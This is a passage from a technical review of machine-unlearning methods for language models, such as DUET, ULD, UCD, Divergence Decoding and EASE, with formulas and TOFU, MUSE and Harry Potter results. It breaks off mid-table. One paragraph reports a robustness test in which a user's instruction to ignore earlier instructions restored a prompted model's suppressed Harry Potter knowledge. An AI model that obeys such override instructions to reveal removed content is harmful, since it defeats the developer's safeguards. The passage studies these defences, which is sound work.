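Refusal training can mean ordinary training on written refusals, which hardly changed the model's answers about Harry Potter here, or preference training towards refusals, which badly damaged a model in Ji and colleagues' tests. Focusing on the first token does not explain DUET's advantage, because training on only the first word of written refusals left the score at 39.0. Matching logits seems to matter, since DUET lowered the score to 5.7 even when it copied just one logit per question, although the score on unrelated questions fell to 63.2 in that setting.

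The student can be only as selective as its teacher. When the teacher was instructed not to answer any question, the Harry Potter score fell only to 25.6 and the score on unrelated questions dropped to 50.5. Copying the teacher is still harder to override than using the prompt directly. When a user added an instruction to ignore earlier ones, the prompted model's Harry Potter score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3.

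DUET also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 63.7% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its MMLU score did not fall. Ordinary refusal training left the biology score at 64.8%. Still, a low overlap score on the Harry Potter questions mainly shows that the model refuses, because a refusal shares few words with a correct answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or only declines to show it.

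### Do plausible substitutes teach falsehoods?

Zhong and colleagues want a model to refuse clearly rather than produce misinformation. AltPO obviously conflicts with this aim, because it trains a model to prefer statements that the developer knows to be false. UNDIAL and SHRED conflict with it less directly, by promoting whatever wrong answer was already likely.

The usual reply is that a retrained model would guess too. One TOFU question is about the birth date of the invented author Rajeev Majumdar, which is June 9, 1951. In Hu and colleagues' test, the retrained model gave August 12, 1971. The SHRED model gave March 25, 1951, which has the wrong month and day but still has the right year. The model trained to refuse output a statement that it couldn't provide that information.

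Retrained models can also assign high probability to made-up answers. Mekala and colleagues found that their retrained model gave its own answers to the forgotten questions an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for AltPO with five alternatives and 0.65 with ten. Training on several conflicting answers therefore makes a model less confident in its false answers than retraining would. The researchers suggest that a developer could then filter out low-confidence answers.

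This reply works if the aim is to resemble the retrained model, but the invented answers can still do harm. An invented birthplace misleads nobody if the author is fictitious, but it is a false claim if the person is real, and someone who asked for their records to be deleted may be just as unhappy with made-up ones. Fine-tuning on TOFU also teaches a model to answer every question about an author in a confident full sentence, so retrained models on this benchmark may guess more readily than a general assistant would.

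In privacy cases, a refusal can itself reveal information. If a model answers questions about every minor author except one, anyone who notices can infer whose data the developer removed. Hiding the removal rarely matters for a copyrighted novel or a weapons manual, so a clear refusal is the better substitute there.

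## Unlearning from Logit Difference: subtracting one assistant model

Nearly all the methods so far change the original model's weights, so the developer has to decide how strongly to suppress the unwanted text or what should replace it. Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), by Ji and colleagues, instead trains a small assistant model to learn the forget set as thoroughly as it can, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's at every token. They reason that what a model should remember is much harder to handle than what it should forget, so it makes sense to train a model on the smaller task of learning the forget set.

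### What the subtraction does

ULD's logits are $l_{\text{original}} - \alpha \, l_{\text{assistant}}$, with α as the strength setting. Since softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, this is the same as dividing the original model's probabilities by a power of the assistant's and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{ULD}}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{assistant}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

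For the Newton prompt, the original logits are 5, 2 and 1. If the assistant trained on the biography has logits of 4, 0 and 0, it gives "physicist" a probability of 0.96.

| α | Logits after subtraction | P(physicist) | P(musician) | P(chef) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
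| 2 | −3, 2, 1 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The retrained model gives "physicist" a probability of 0.42, so α = 0.5 forgets too little and α = 1 too much. "Musician" stays 2.7 times as likely as "chef" at every α, unlike under gradient ascent, because the assistant gives both words the same logit. On the Aristotle prompt, an assistant that gives every token the same logit leaves the probabilities unchanged at any α.

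A real assistant's logits are never perfectly flat, so subtracting them can distort the probability of any of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. If the assistant's logit for a nonsense token is 12 below the rest, subtraction at α = 0.75 makes that token about 8,000 times more likely relative to the others. Ji and colleagues therefore add a filter from earlier decoding methods such as contrastive decoding, where it excludes any token whose probability under the original model is far below that of the most likely token.

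### Training the assistant in reverse

Ordinary unlearning raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The assistant's training does the opposite. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log p_a(y \mid x)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} \log p_a(v \mid x)\right]$$

where $p_a$ is the assistant's probability, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary and β the weight on the retain set. The first term is the usual training loss, which cannot fall below zero. The second is the cross-entropy against a uniform distribution. It reaches its minimum, $\log |V|$ or about 10.4 for Llama 2, when the assistant considers every token equally likely. Neither term can run away as the loss does in gradient ascent.

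A uniform target is harmless here only because the method subtracts the assistant's output from the original model's. When Ji and colleagues trained the original model itself towards a uniform distribution on TOFU's 10% forget set, forget quality was 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and model utility fell to 0.

Under this design, the retain set also no longer has to represent everything the model should keep, because that knowledge stays in the original model, whose weights do not change. If the assistant never learned where Geoffrey Hinton was born, subtracting its logits does not remove the answer, so it does not need training to preserve that fact.

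Ji and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. An assistant can generalize from the forget set to "neighboring knowledge". After training on facts about twenty fictitious authors, it might predict similar birthplaces and book titles for any author. To prevent this, they use GPT-3.5 to write extra training data from the forget set. They add two paraphrases of each question and answer to the forget data, so that the assistant learns to recognise the facts in other words. They also add two wrong answers to each question to the retain data, on which the assistant learns to give every token equal probability. On the 10% task, each side has 1,200 examples, and only 400 of those on the retain side are ordinary retained data.

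Removing those 400 lowered model utility only from 0.62 to 0.61, which supports the argument that the assistant doesn't need a representative retain set. Forget quality dropped from 0.52 to 0.22, still well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Forgetting can keep growing even though the assistant's loss is bounded. The loss on "physicist" approaches zero only as that word's logit keeps rising above the others. In the toy case, widening the gap from 4 to 8 lowers the loss only from 0.036 to 0.0007, but it doubles the amount subtracted. At α = 0.75, the probability of "physicist" then falls from 0.42 to 0.04. The length of the assistant's training therefore affects the strength of unlearning, as α does.

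The wrong answers may limit this growth. When a right and a wrong answer begin with the same words, the assistant gets two targets for the next token: the correct token and the uniform distribution. Ji and colleagues set β to 6.5. With this value, if the assistant sees each target equally often, the best compromise gives the correct token a probability of about 0.13 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. The correct token's logit then settles about 8.5 above the others.

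### Building and running the assistant

Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the first 8 of the original model's 32 layers and the final component that turns activations into logits. They freeze all of these weights and train only small added LoRA matrices, which have about 20 million parameters. The paper gives this as 0.02% of the original model in one place and 0.2% in another. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the correct figure is 0.28%, which appears in Ji's slides.

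One epoch of this training took less than a third of the time NPO needed. LoRA made the competing methods faster, but they forgot less well and were still slower than ULD.

Subtraction also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, so that each logit refers to the same token in both. An assistant cut from the original model has the same vocabulary, but a small model from another family usually does not. Merchant and Levy (2026) loosened this requirement in *Divergence Decoding*, a method with two assistants, by matching tokens by their text. Assistants from other model families then worked nearly as well as those from the same family.

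ULD reduces the work of training but adds computation in use, because both models must run for every token. Merchant and Levy estimate the extra computation as the assistants' parameters divided by the original model's. For ULD that is about a quarter, since the assistant has 8 of the 32 layers. The LoRA matrices alter the activations in those layers, so the original model can't reuse the assistant's calculations, although the two can share the frozen weights in memory. Running the models in parallel can avoid most of the delay. In Merchant and Levy's tests, computation rose roughly in line with their estimate, but users' waiting time generally grew by less than 0.1%.

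### Results on TOFU

Ji and colleagues tested ULD on the chat version of Llama-2-7B with α = 0.75. The table gives forget quality (FQ) and model utility (MU) on the three tasks, and the ROUGE score on retained authors for the 10% task:

| Method | FQ, 1% | MU, 1% | FQ, 5% | MU, 5% | FQ, 10% | MU, 10% | Retained authors, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.001 | 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.62 | 98.2 |
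| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 15.3 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
| ULD | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

ULD did best on both scores in all three tasks. The final version of the paper changes ULD's forget quality on the 10% task from 0.48 to 0.52 and leaves the rest of the row the same. On that task, ULD's answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the true answers about as much as the retrained model's did (42.6 against 39.8). NPO scored 15.2, and a score that low usually means broken sentences.

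One question asks for memorable books by the invented author Takashi Nakamura. The original model listed *The Breath Between Waves* and three others. With NPO, the model still named that title, and with gradient ascent it repeated the word "work". With ULD, it listed *The Embedded Eclipse*, *Kaleidoscope City* and *Radiant Railways*, which are fluent, invented titles like those the retrained model gave.

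But the sentence around the titles had hardly changed. The original answer begins with the author's "flair" and says he "authored memorable tomes", while ULD's answer says he has a "flamboyant style" and "penned memorable tomes". The retrained model phrased its answer quite differently. The assistant had memorized the whole sentence, so the subtraction seems to have removed the titles and also replaced ordinary words with near-synonyms.

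The comparison with NPO is less reliable than it looks in the table, because the competing methods all shared one learning rate and a retain weight of 1, while ULD had its own learning rate and a retain weight of 6.5. On the 10% task, Mekala and colleagues' tuned version of NPO beat ULD on both scores, with 0.68 and 0.64.

### Does ULD really lose no utility?

Ji and colleagues claim that ULD "loses 0% of model utility", while the strongest competitor loses an average of 17%. They name that competitor as NPO, but the 17% figure matches only the version with the ordinary retain loss, and plain NPO lost nearly half of the model's utility.

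ULD's own figure is correct for model utility, but the ROUGE score on retained authors fell as ULD forgot more authors. It was 98.3 after ULD forgot 1% of them, 93.4 after 5% and 85.9 after 10%, while the retrained model scored at least 98.1 each time. The retained authors are the ones who most resemble the forgotten ones, so an imperfectly flat assistant should do damage there.

Because model utility is a harmonic mean of nine numbers, this loss barely changes it. If one number falls from 0.982 to 0.859 and the others stay the same, utility drops only from 0.62 to 0.61. ULD's 85.9 is still far better than the 41.1 of NPO with a retain loss. ULD did cause collateral damage on this task, but much less than competing methods at the settings tested.

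For every method, Ji and colleagues report the epoch with the highest forget quality. A developer could not select a checkpoint this way, because computing forget quality requires the retrained model. The rule also disadvantages unstable methods, because it ignores utility and may pick an epoch after the model has collapsed. ULD's utility stayed steady throughout training, so its results depended less on when training stopped. Reporting the best of ten epochs gives an optimistic estimate of forget quality, and the results have no error bars.

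Later tests were less favourable to ULD. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured a utility of 0.58 for ULD on the 10% task, barely above the 0.56 for NPO with a retain loss. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models used as agents, found that 73% to 89% of ULD's outputs were degenerate in three of the benchmark's tests.

### What the paraphrases and wrong answers contribute

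ULD's results depend heavily on the extra data from GPT-3.5. Ji and colleagues removed each kind in turn on the 10% task:

| Paraphrases | Wrong answers | Forget quality | ROUGE, forgotten authors | Model utility | ROUGE, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 0.53 | 34.1 |
| No | Yes | 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 0.63 | 84.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 12.7 | 0.55 | 72.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 42.4 | 0.62 | 86.4 |

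An appendix to the paper gives different numbers for the first three rows, but they are identical to a rival method's and look like a copying error.

When the assistant is trained with wrong answers but without paraphrases, the ROUGE scores look excellent, but forget quality is about a billionth. This can happen because the truth ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer, and an assistant that has memorized only the original wording gives that paraphrase a low probability. The subtraction then removes the memorized sentence but leaves other wordings of the same fact likely, which is another case of the squeezing effect.

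Without the wrong answers, the model's answers about forgotten authors overlapped with the true ones far less than the retrained model's do, and its answers about retained authors got worse. The assistant had presumably learned the general style of TOFU answers, so subtracting its logits suppressed that style everywhere. Forget quality was still 0.51, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

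Both kinds of data also resemble the answers in TOFU's test. This is a legitimate way to train, because the extra data come from the forget set, not the test, and real users also rephrase their questions. But it probably helps ULD more on this benchmark than it would on one that measures forgetting differently.

To check whether the added data alone explained ULD's lead, Ji and colleagues gave the other methods the same data. NPO with a KL term got worse, with forget quality falling from 0.07 to 0.0001 and utility from 0.32 to 0.08. Ji's slides describe the added data as "mostly useful for our method". The test is not entirely fair, because tripling the forget set without changing the number of epochs also triples the number of unlearning steps. A method that was already losing utility would probably lose more.

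Relying on GPT-3.5 also has practical drawbacks. Ji and colleagues concede that suitable extra data may be hard to create for other forget sets. Someone who wants their private records removed might object if the developer sends those records to an outside model for paraphrasing.

### Forgetting the Harry Potter books

For a second test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, for one epoch on 400 passages from the Harry Potter books, then tried to make it forget them. The retain set was 400 paragraphs of ordinary web text. They used ROUGE to measure how closely the model's continuations of passages from the books matched the original text. They used perplexity to measure how poorly the model predicted Wikipedia text, so lower perplexity is better.

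| Model | ROUGE, book passages | Perplexity | Accuracy on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the books | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.24 |
| Original model, after fine-tuning | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 48.13 | 35.59 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0 | 17.59 | 55.41 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.77 |
| ULD | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.85 |

ULD lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. This is the strongest evidence that subtraction can leave unrelated abilities intact, but none of these tests covers knowledge closely related to the books, where the damage appeared on TOFU.

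The forgetting was less precise. ULD's ROUGE score was about half that of the model before it studied the passages, so ULD over-forgot by that standard, though the paper treats the low score as a success. The subtraction weight α was only 0.5 here, compared with 0.75 on TOFU, where the ROUGE score stayed slightly above the retrained model's. The smaller α went with stronger forgetting because the two tasks had different models and assistants.

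The test was also fairly easy because the model had only weakly memorized the text after one epoch of fine-tuning. In one passage, Voldemort complains that Dumbledore tried to keep the Elder Wand from him. After ULD, the model continued with Dumbledore keeping "Severus safe" instead, then mentioned Lord Voldemort. That change may satisfy a copyright holder, but the model evidently retained information about the characters.

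### Why Newton "never existed"

Ji and colleagues also tested ULD on the three birth questions that had led gradient ascent to repeat "Christmas". ULD gave the original model's answers about Aristotle and Hinton after one, five and ten epochs, even though the retain set did not cover Hinton.

The answers about Newton were odder. After one epoch, ULD still gave his birthday as Christmas Day, in "either 1642 or 1643", and misspelled his birthplace. After five, its answer was that Newton "was never born" but was an English mathematician and physicist. After ten, it was that he "never existed" and was a fictional character. The paper calls ULD's outputs sensible on all three questions, which somewhat overstates their quality. They are mostly fluent, but a model retrained without one biography would still have learned from many other texts that Newton was a real person.

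The formula helps explain this error. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* shows that ULD is equivalent to a method with two reference models, one for the original model and one for the retrained model, in which the second always gives a uniform distribution. In effect, ULD assumes that a model trained without the forget set would give every next word the same probability. The subtraction therefore removes everything the assistant learned from the biography, including knowledge also found in other texts. Lowering α reduces the error but cannot separate this shared knowledge from what is found only in the biography, and developers have to choose α by hand.

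Later designs add a second assistant to make this separation. Some replace the uniform distribution with a model trained on retained data. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* trains its second assistant on the retained examples closest to the forget set, to compensate for what the first assistant removes.

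## Two assistants: estimating what the forget set added

A second assistant can reduce the error behind ULD's answer that Newton "never existed". If one small model is trained on the forget set and another is not, subtracting the second model's output from the first's cancels the knowledge both have from other texts and leaves an estimate of what the forget set alone added.

### A ratio of two small models

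Retraining a large model is too expensive, but retraining one a tenth of its size may be affordable. Call the small model that has studied the forget set the exposed assistant, and the one that has not the clean assistant. The methods in this family assume that the forget set changed the large model in much the same way as it changed the small one. The gap between the assistants can then stand in for the unknown gap between the original and the retrained model:

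$$l_{\text{unlearned}} = l_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(l_{\text{exposed}} - l_{\text{clean}})$$

As with ULD, subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities. Since logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, raising *e* to the power of both sides gives

$$p_{\text{unlearned}} \propto p_{\text{original}} \times \left(\frac{p_{\text{clean}}}{p_{\text{exposed}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Merchant and Levy connect this form to the "product of experts", Geoffrey Hinton's 1999 framework for multiplying the outputs of several probability models.

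For the Newton prompt, suppose the exposed assistant's logits for "physicist", "musician" and "chef" are 3, 0 and 0, and the clean assistant's are 1, 0 and 0. The clean assistant still gives "physicist" the highest probability, 0.58, because Newton appears in other texts too. The exposed assistant gives it 0.91, so the ratio of clean to exposed is 0.63. For each of the other two words, the ratio is 4.7. With α = 1, the original logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 3, 2 and 1, and the probability of "physicist" falls from 0.94 to 0.67. With α = 1.5, the logits become 2, 2 and 1, which give exactly the retrained model's distribution.

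The method can work even if both assistants make inaccurate predictions about Newton. The clean assistant assigns equal probability to "musician" and "chef", unlike the retrained model, but the other assistant has the same error, so it cancels when one assistant's logits are subtracted from the other's.

### Offset unlearning: a forgetting loss for the assistant

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to unlearn from a model without changing its weights, provided that its owner reveals the logits. The method starts with two identical copies of a small model, so the difference between their outputs is initially zero on every prompt. It freezes one copy and trains the other with a conventional unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, computed on the combined output of the original model and both copies.

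The trained copy replaces the clean assistant in the formula, but it learns whatever correction raises the loss on the forget set rather than learning to predict what a clean model would.

The test on TOFU used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and two 7-billion-parameter copies. The goal was to make the larger model forget ten authors. For a fair comparison, each method's learning rate was adjusted until its ROUGE score on those authors was close to the retrained model's 38.9. "Direct" below means applying the same loss to the larger model.

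| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent, offset | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term, direct | 39.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term, offset | 39.6 | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 |
| Refusals, direct | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
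| Refusals, offset | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

The offset version leaves the large model's weights unchanged. With gradient ascent, it kept much more knowledge of real authors than direct training did. But on the retained fictitious authors, who most resemble the forgotten ones, it had lower ROUGE scores than direct training under every loss tested.

Ji and colleagues found much worse results for offset unlearning when they compared it with ULD, also on a task of forgetting ten authors. Model utility fell to 0 both with gradient ascent plus a KL term and with refusals. With NPO, utility was 0.59 but forget quality was only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

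The settings explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate to stop near the retrained model, while Ji and colleagues did not tune it separately. Their gradient-ascent version scored 1.2 ROUGE on the forgotten authors, far past the target. Poor tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because Merchant and Levy searched over learning rates for offset unlearning and its utility was still only 0.13, on a scale where the original model's is 1.

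Gradient ascent has no stopping point, even when it is run on a small model. The trained copy's logits can keep falling, and the formula lowers the large model's logits by the same amount. ULD trains its assistant with a bounded loss, so the assistant's training objective seems to matter as much as the subtraction.

The results here also depend on the strength, α. Huang and colleagues trained with α = 1 and then varied it when generating answers. One TOFU question asks for the main genre of the invented author Hina Ameen, which is geology. At 0.2 and 0.5, the combined model still answered geology. At 1 it gave a fluent wrong answer, mythology, and at 2 its sentences started to become incoherent. At 5, the ROUGE score on forgotten authors was below 10, but the model was also unusable on everything else.

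### UCD: when the subtraction is exact

A simpler choice is to train both assistants in the ordinary way. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD* (short for unlearning via contrastive decoding), fine-tune one copy of a small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then apply the formula. They also state when the result is exact. If there is a number $m$ such that, for every token,

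$$l_{\text{exposed}} - l_{\text{clean}} = m\,(l_{\text{original}} - l_{\text{retrained}})$$

then setting α = 1/m recovers the retrained model. In the Newton example, the assistants' gap is 2 and the large models' gap is 3, so $m$ is 2/3 and α should be 1.5. If the proportion varies between $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the tokens that the forget set made more likely, they recommend an α between $1/c_2$ and $1/c_1$, which gives an approximate match.

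The condition is hard to meet. Even when it holds, $m$ can differ between prompts, but a developer normally sets one α for all of them. If the forget set shifted the small model two thirds as much as the large one on Newton's profession but only half as much on Newton's birthplace, α = 1.5 would be right for the profession and too weak for the birthplace. Nobody can check the condition directly, because that requires the retrained model.

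On the News task of MUSE, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 7-billion-parameter assistants, UCD nevertheless came close to the retrained model:

| Method | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Utility | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |
| UCD, α = 0.1 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 43.1 | −100 |
| UCD, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 | −99.9 |
| UCD, α = 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | +9.6 |
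| Clipped version | 27.1 | 39.8 | 46.7 | −80.4 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | +64.6 |
| UCD with NPO model as clean assistant | 1.4 | 25.5 | 28.1 | +63.9 |
| Clipped version with NPO model as clean assistant | 3.0 | 36.1 | 39.3 | +59.8 |

At α = 0.5, the model had stopped reciting most of the articles, but a membership inference attack could still identify them about as easily as at α = 0.1. Between 0.5 and 1, the leakage score moved from severe under-forgetting to mild over-forgetting. The best α was the largest one tried, so a higher α might have done better on some measures.

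The clipped version subtracts the gap only where it is positive, so it never directly raises a token's logit. Suriyakumar and colleagues call it "more conservative". With a proper clean assistant, it had slightly higher utility, but its privacy leakage score was far outside the acceptable range.

A clean assistant can be hard to obtain. Suriyakumar and colleagues skipped the Harry Potter task because every Llama 2 model might already have been trained on the books, so they would have had to train a clean one from scratch. As a substitute, they tried a model already trained with NPO to forget the text. They report that this improves on NPO alone, but on News the unclipped version lowered utility from 34.3 to 28.1 and moved knowledge memorization further below the retrained model's. The clipped version had higher utility than NPO alone and a knowledge memorization score close to the retrained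 model's, but it still over-forgot verbatim text.

On TOFU, they report that UCD is indistinguishable from retraining and has higher utility than the retrained model. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, UCD's utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for retraining. They attribute the higher utility to contrastive decoding, which other researchers have found to improve the quality of generated text. A weak reference model may be another reason. In their detailed results for the 13-billion-parameter model, the baseline, apparently the retrained model, has a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the retained authors and 0.40 on the forgotten ones. A model that had learned the retained authors properly should score close to 1 on them.

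UCD made unlearning possible on hardware too small for most competing methods. Training the assistants for the 70-billion-parameter model took two 48-gigabyte GPUs. Gradient ascent needed eight 141-gigabyte GPUs, and NPO ran out of memory on the same eight. At inference, however, UCD needs four of the 141-gigabyte GPUs, while an ordinary unlearned model needs one.

### Divergence Decoding: choosing the strength

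Merchant and Levy use the same formula in the linear version of their method, Divergence Decoding, and add a version based on ranks. The rank version uses the assistants to estimate how strongly each token is associated with the forget set, then blocks the top $k$ tokens. A token that barely makes the list is blocked just as completely as one with a much stronger association.

They tested both on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B and assistants of 1 billion parameters. The exposed assistant had trained on all 200 authors and the clean one on the 180 retained authors. Training the exposed assistant on the forget set alone would have given it a ninth as much data as the clean one, so the gap between them would partly have reflected how much data each had trained on.

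They use the scores from *OpenUnlearning* instead of forget quality and model utility. A higher score is always better. The privacy score falls if a model forgets either too little or too much, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
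| Linear, α = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Linear, α = 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Linear, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Linear, α = 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Linear, α = 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Rank, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Distilled into one model | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
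| Offset unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

At α = 1.5, the linear version is almost identical to the retrained model on all three measures. It forgets too little at α = 0.5 and too much at α = 4. Utility hardly changes up to α = 2, so a developer watching only that score would not notice when forgetting had gone too far. The overall score is also a poor guide, since it drops only from 0.78 to 0.75 between α = 1.5 and α = 4.

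The best α was 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter assistants. We would expect this from UCD's condition if a larger assistant reproduces more of the large model's gap, because $m$ is then closer to 1.

The rank version scores 0.85 overall, higher than the retrained model's 0.78. Because the score rewards forgetting beyond what retraining would achieve, this is a sign of over-forgetting rather than a closer match to the retrained model.

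Assistants from other model families, which worked nearly as well on MUSE, reached an overall score of at most 0.59 on TOFU.

On MUSE News, Divergence Decoding was only marginally better than the strongest competing methods at forgetting knowledge, and it was worse than some of them at forgetting verbatim text. Merchant and Levy suggest that the method's advantage comes from the assistants' ability to capture meaning, which helps with complicated questions. Blocking a memorized passage may need only a filter that matches its wording. Their test with very crude assistants, trigram models that predict each word from counts of three-word sequences, supports this. The trigram models performed surprisingly well on parts of MUSE, mostly where questions closely followed the training text, but failed almost completely on TOFU.

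The best α also depended on the measure. For question answering on MUSE, it was 0.8 with assistants of 1.3 billion parameters and 1.0 with assistants of 2.7 billion, but the privacy results were best at about 1.5. Exact proportionality would have made the same α best in every case, so it evidently did not hold here.

Merchant and Levy describe a use in finance where forgetting too little and forgetting too much are both problems. Someone testing a trading strategy on past data might want a model to forget the 2008 financial crisis, so that it predicts using only the information available beforehand. If people at the time saw a 20% chance of recession, a model that forgot too much would put the chance below 20% and give misleading test results.

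Running three models for every token may be impractical, so the experimenters also distilled the linear version into a single model. The three-model combination served as a frozen teacher, and the original model learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the forget set. The distilled model scored 0.73 overall, ahead of NPO and the other gradient methods tested. Across many sampled answers to each question, it leaked forgotten facts about as rarely as the retrained model.

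Distillation can build logit subtraction into a model's weights, so the two families overlap. It still avoids the main weakness of gradient ascent because the student trains toward a fixed target from the teacher, as in UNDIAL.

Their cost formula shows when distilling saves computation. If the large model has $N$ parameters, each assistant has $n$, and distillation takes $E$ passes through a forget set of $d$ tokens, it becomes cheaper once the model has processed more than

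$$\frac{3N}{2n}\,E\,d + E\,d$$

tokens in use. With $N$ = 8 billion, $n$ = 1 billion and ten passes, this is 130 times the length of the forget set. For the 0.8 million tokens in MUSE News, that would be about 104 million tokens, which a popular service would process quickly. For a single research project, subtraction would often remain the cheaper choice.

### EASE: what broad suppression gets wrong

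*UCD* and Divergence Decoding can train the clean assistant on all of the retained data. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* begins with an argument about why retained examples close to the forget set matter, and proposes EASE, a method that concentrates on those examples.

Many unlearning methods in effect choose a set of answers and push its total probability below some cap. If the set contains only the memorized sentence, the model can still leak paraphrases of it. A broader set covers the paraphrases but may also include answers to which the retrained model would give high probability. The paper calls this choice the "suppression-scope dilemma".

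Suppose the retrained model gives the chosen set a total probability of $\rho$, and the method caps that probability at a lower value $c$. The error is then at least $\rho - c$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two models' probabilities for any set of answers. The bound holds because the models' probabilities for the chosen set already differ by at least that much. If the retrained model gives the set 30% and the method caps it at 1%, the error is at least 0.29, however well the method handles everything else.

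A second bound uses KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \geq \rho \log\frac{\rho}{c} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-c}$$

For the same numbers, the KL bound is 0.78. Lowering the cap to 0.01% raises it to about 2.2 but hardly changes the total variation bound, which cannot exceed 0.30.

The argument also applies to refusals. Training a model to say "I don't know" 99% of the time limits all other answers to a combined probability of 1%. On TOFU, retrained models confidently invent answers, so a refusal is far from the target. This limit matters only if the aim is to resemble the retrained model. It also does not show that subtraction avoids the problem, because a large enough α can push the combined probability of a set of answers below any limit.

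EASE first uses a sentence encoder, a model that represents texts as vectors, to find the retained questions most similar to any forgotten one. It then trains two assistants, both cut from the original model as in ULD:

- The deletion assistant learns the forget set together with the nearby retained examples.
- The compensation assistant learns only the nearby retained examples.

Both also learn to predict all tokens as equally likely on the more distant retained data, and the compensation assistant does the same on the forget set. EASE subtracts the deletion assistant's logits and adds back the compensation assistant's:

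$$l_{\text{EASE}} = l_{\text{original}} - \beta^{-}\, l_{\text{deletion}} + \beta^{+}\, l_{\text{compensation}}$$

Both assistants learned from the nearby examples, and those effects should largely cancel. A developer can set the two strengths separately, adding back more or less than the deletion assistant removed.

The paper also proves that if the estimated correction for each candidate answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, apart from a constant shared by all candidates, then every answer's probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the retrained model's. With an error of 0.1, the probability can be off by a factor of up to 1.22. Errors of that size at every token of a 20-token answer can multiply to a factor of about 55 in the worst case.

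The other result is that two assistants can approximate the right correction at least as well as one. This is true almost by definition, since setting $\beta^{+}$ to zero leaves only the deletion assistant. The result assumes the best possible strengths, which nobody can compute without the retrained model. A formula for the size of the improvement also assumes that the adjusted weight on the deletion assistant does not become negative, a condition stated only in the proof.

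The experimenters tested the overlap directly with 232 questions they wrote, each about one forgotten and one retained TOFU author. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 1% of the authors. The first column shows ROUGE overlap with the retained author's answer (higher is better), and the other two show leakage about the forgotten author.

| Method | Retained author | Leakage, ROUGE | Leakage, verbatim |
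|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.255 | 0.374 | 0.225 |
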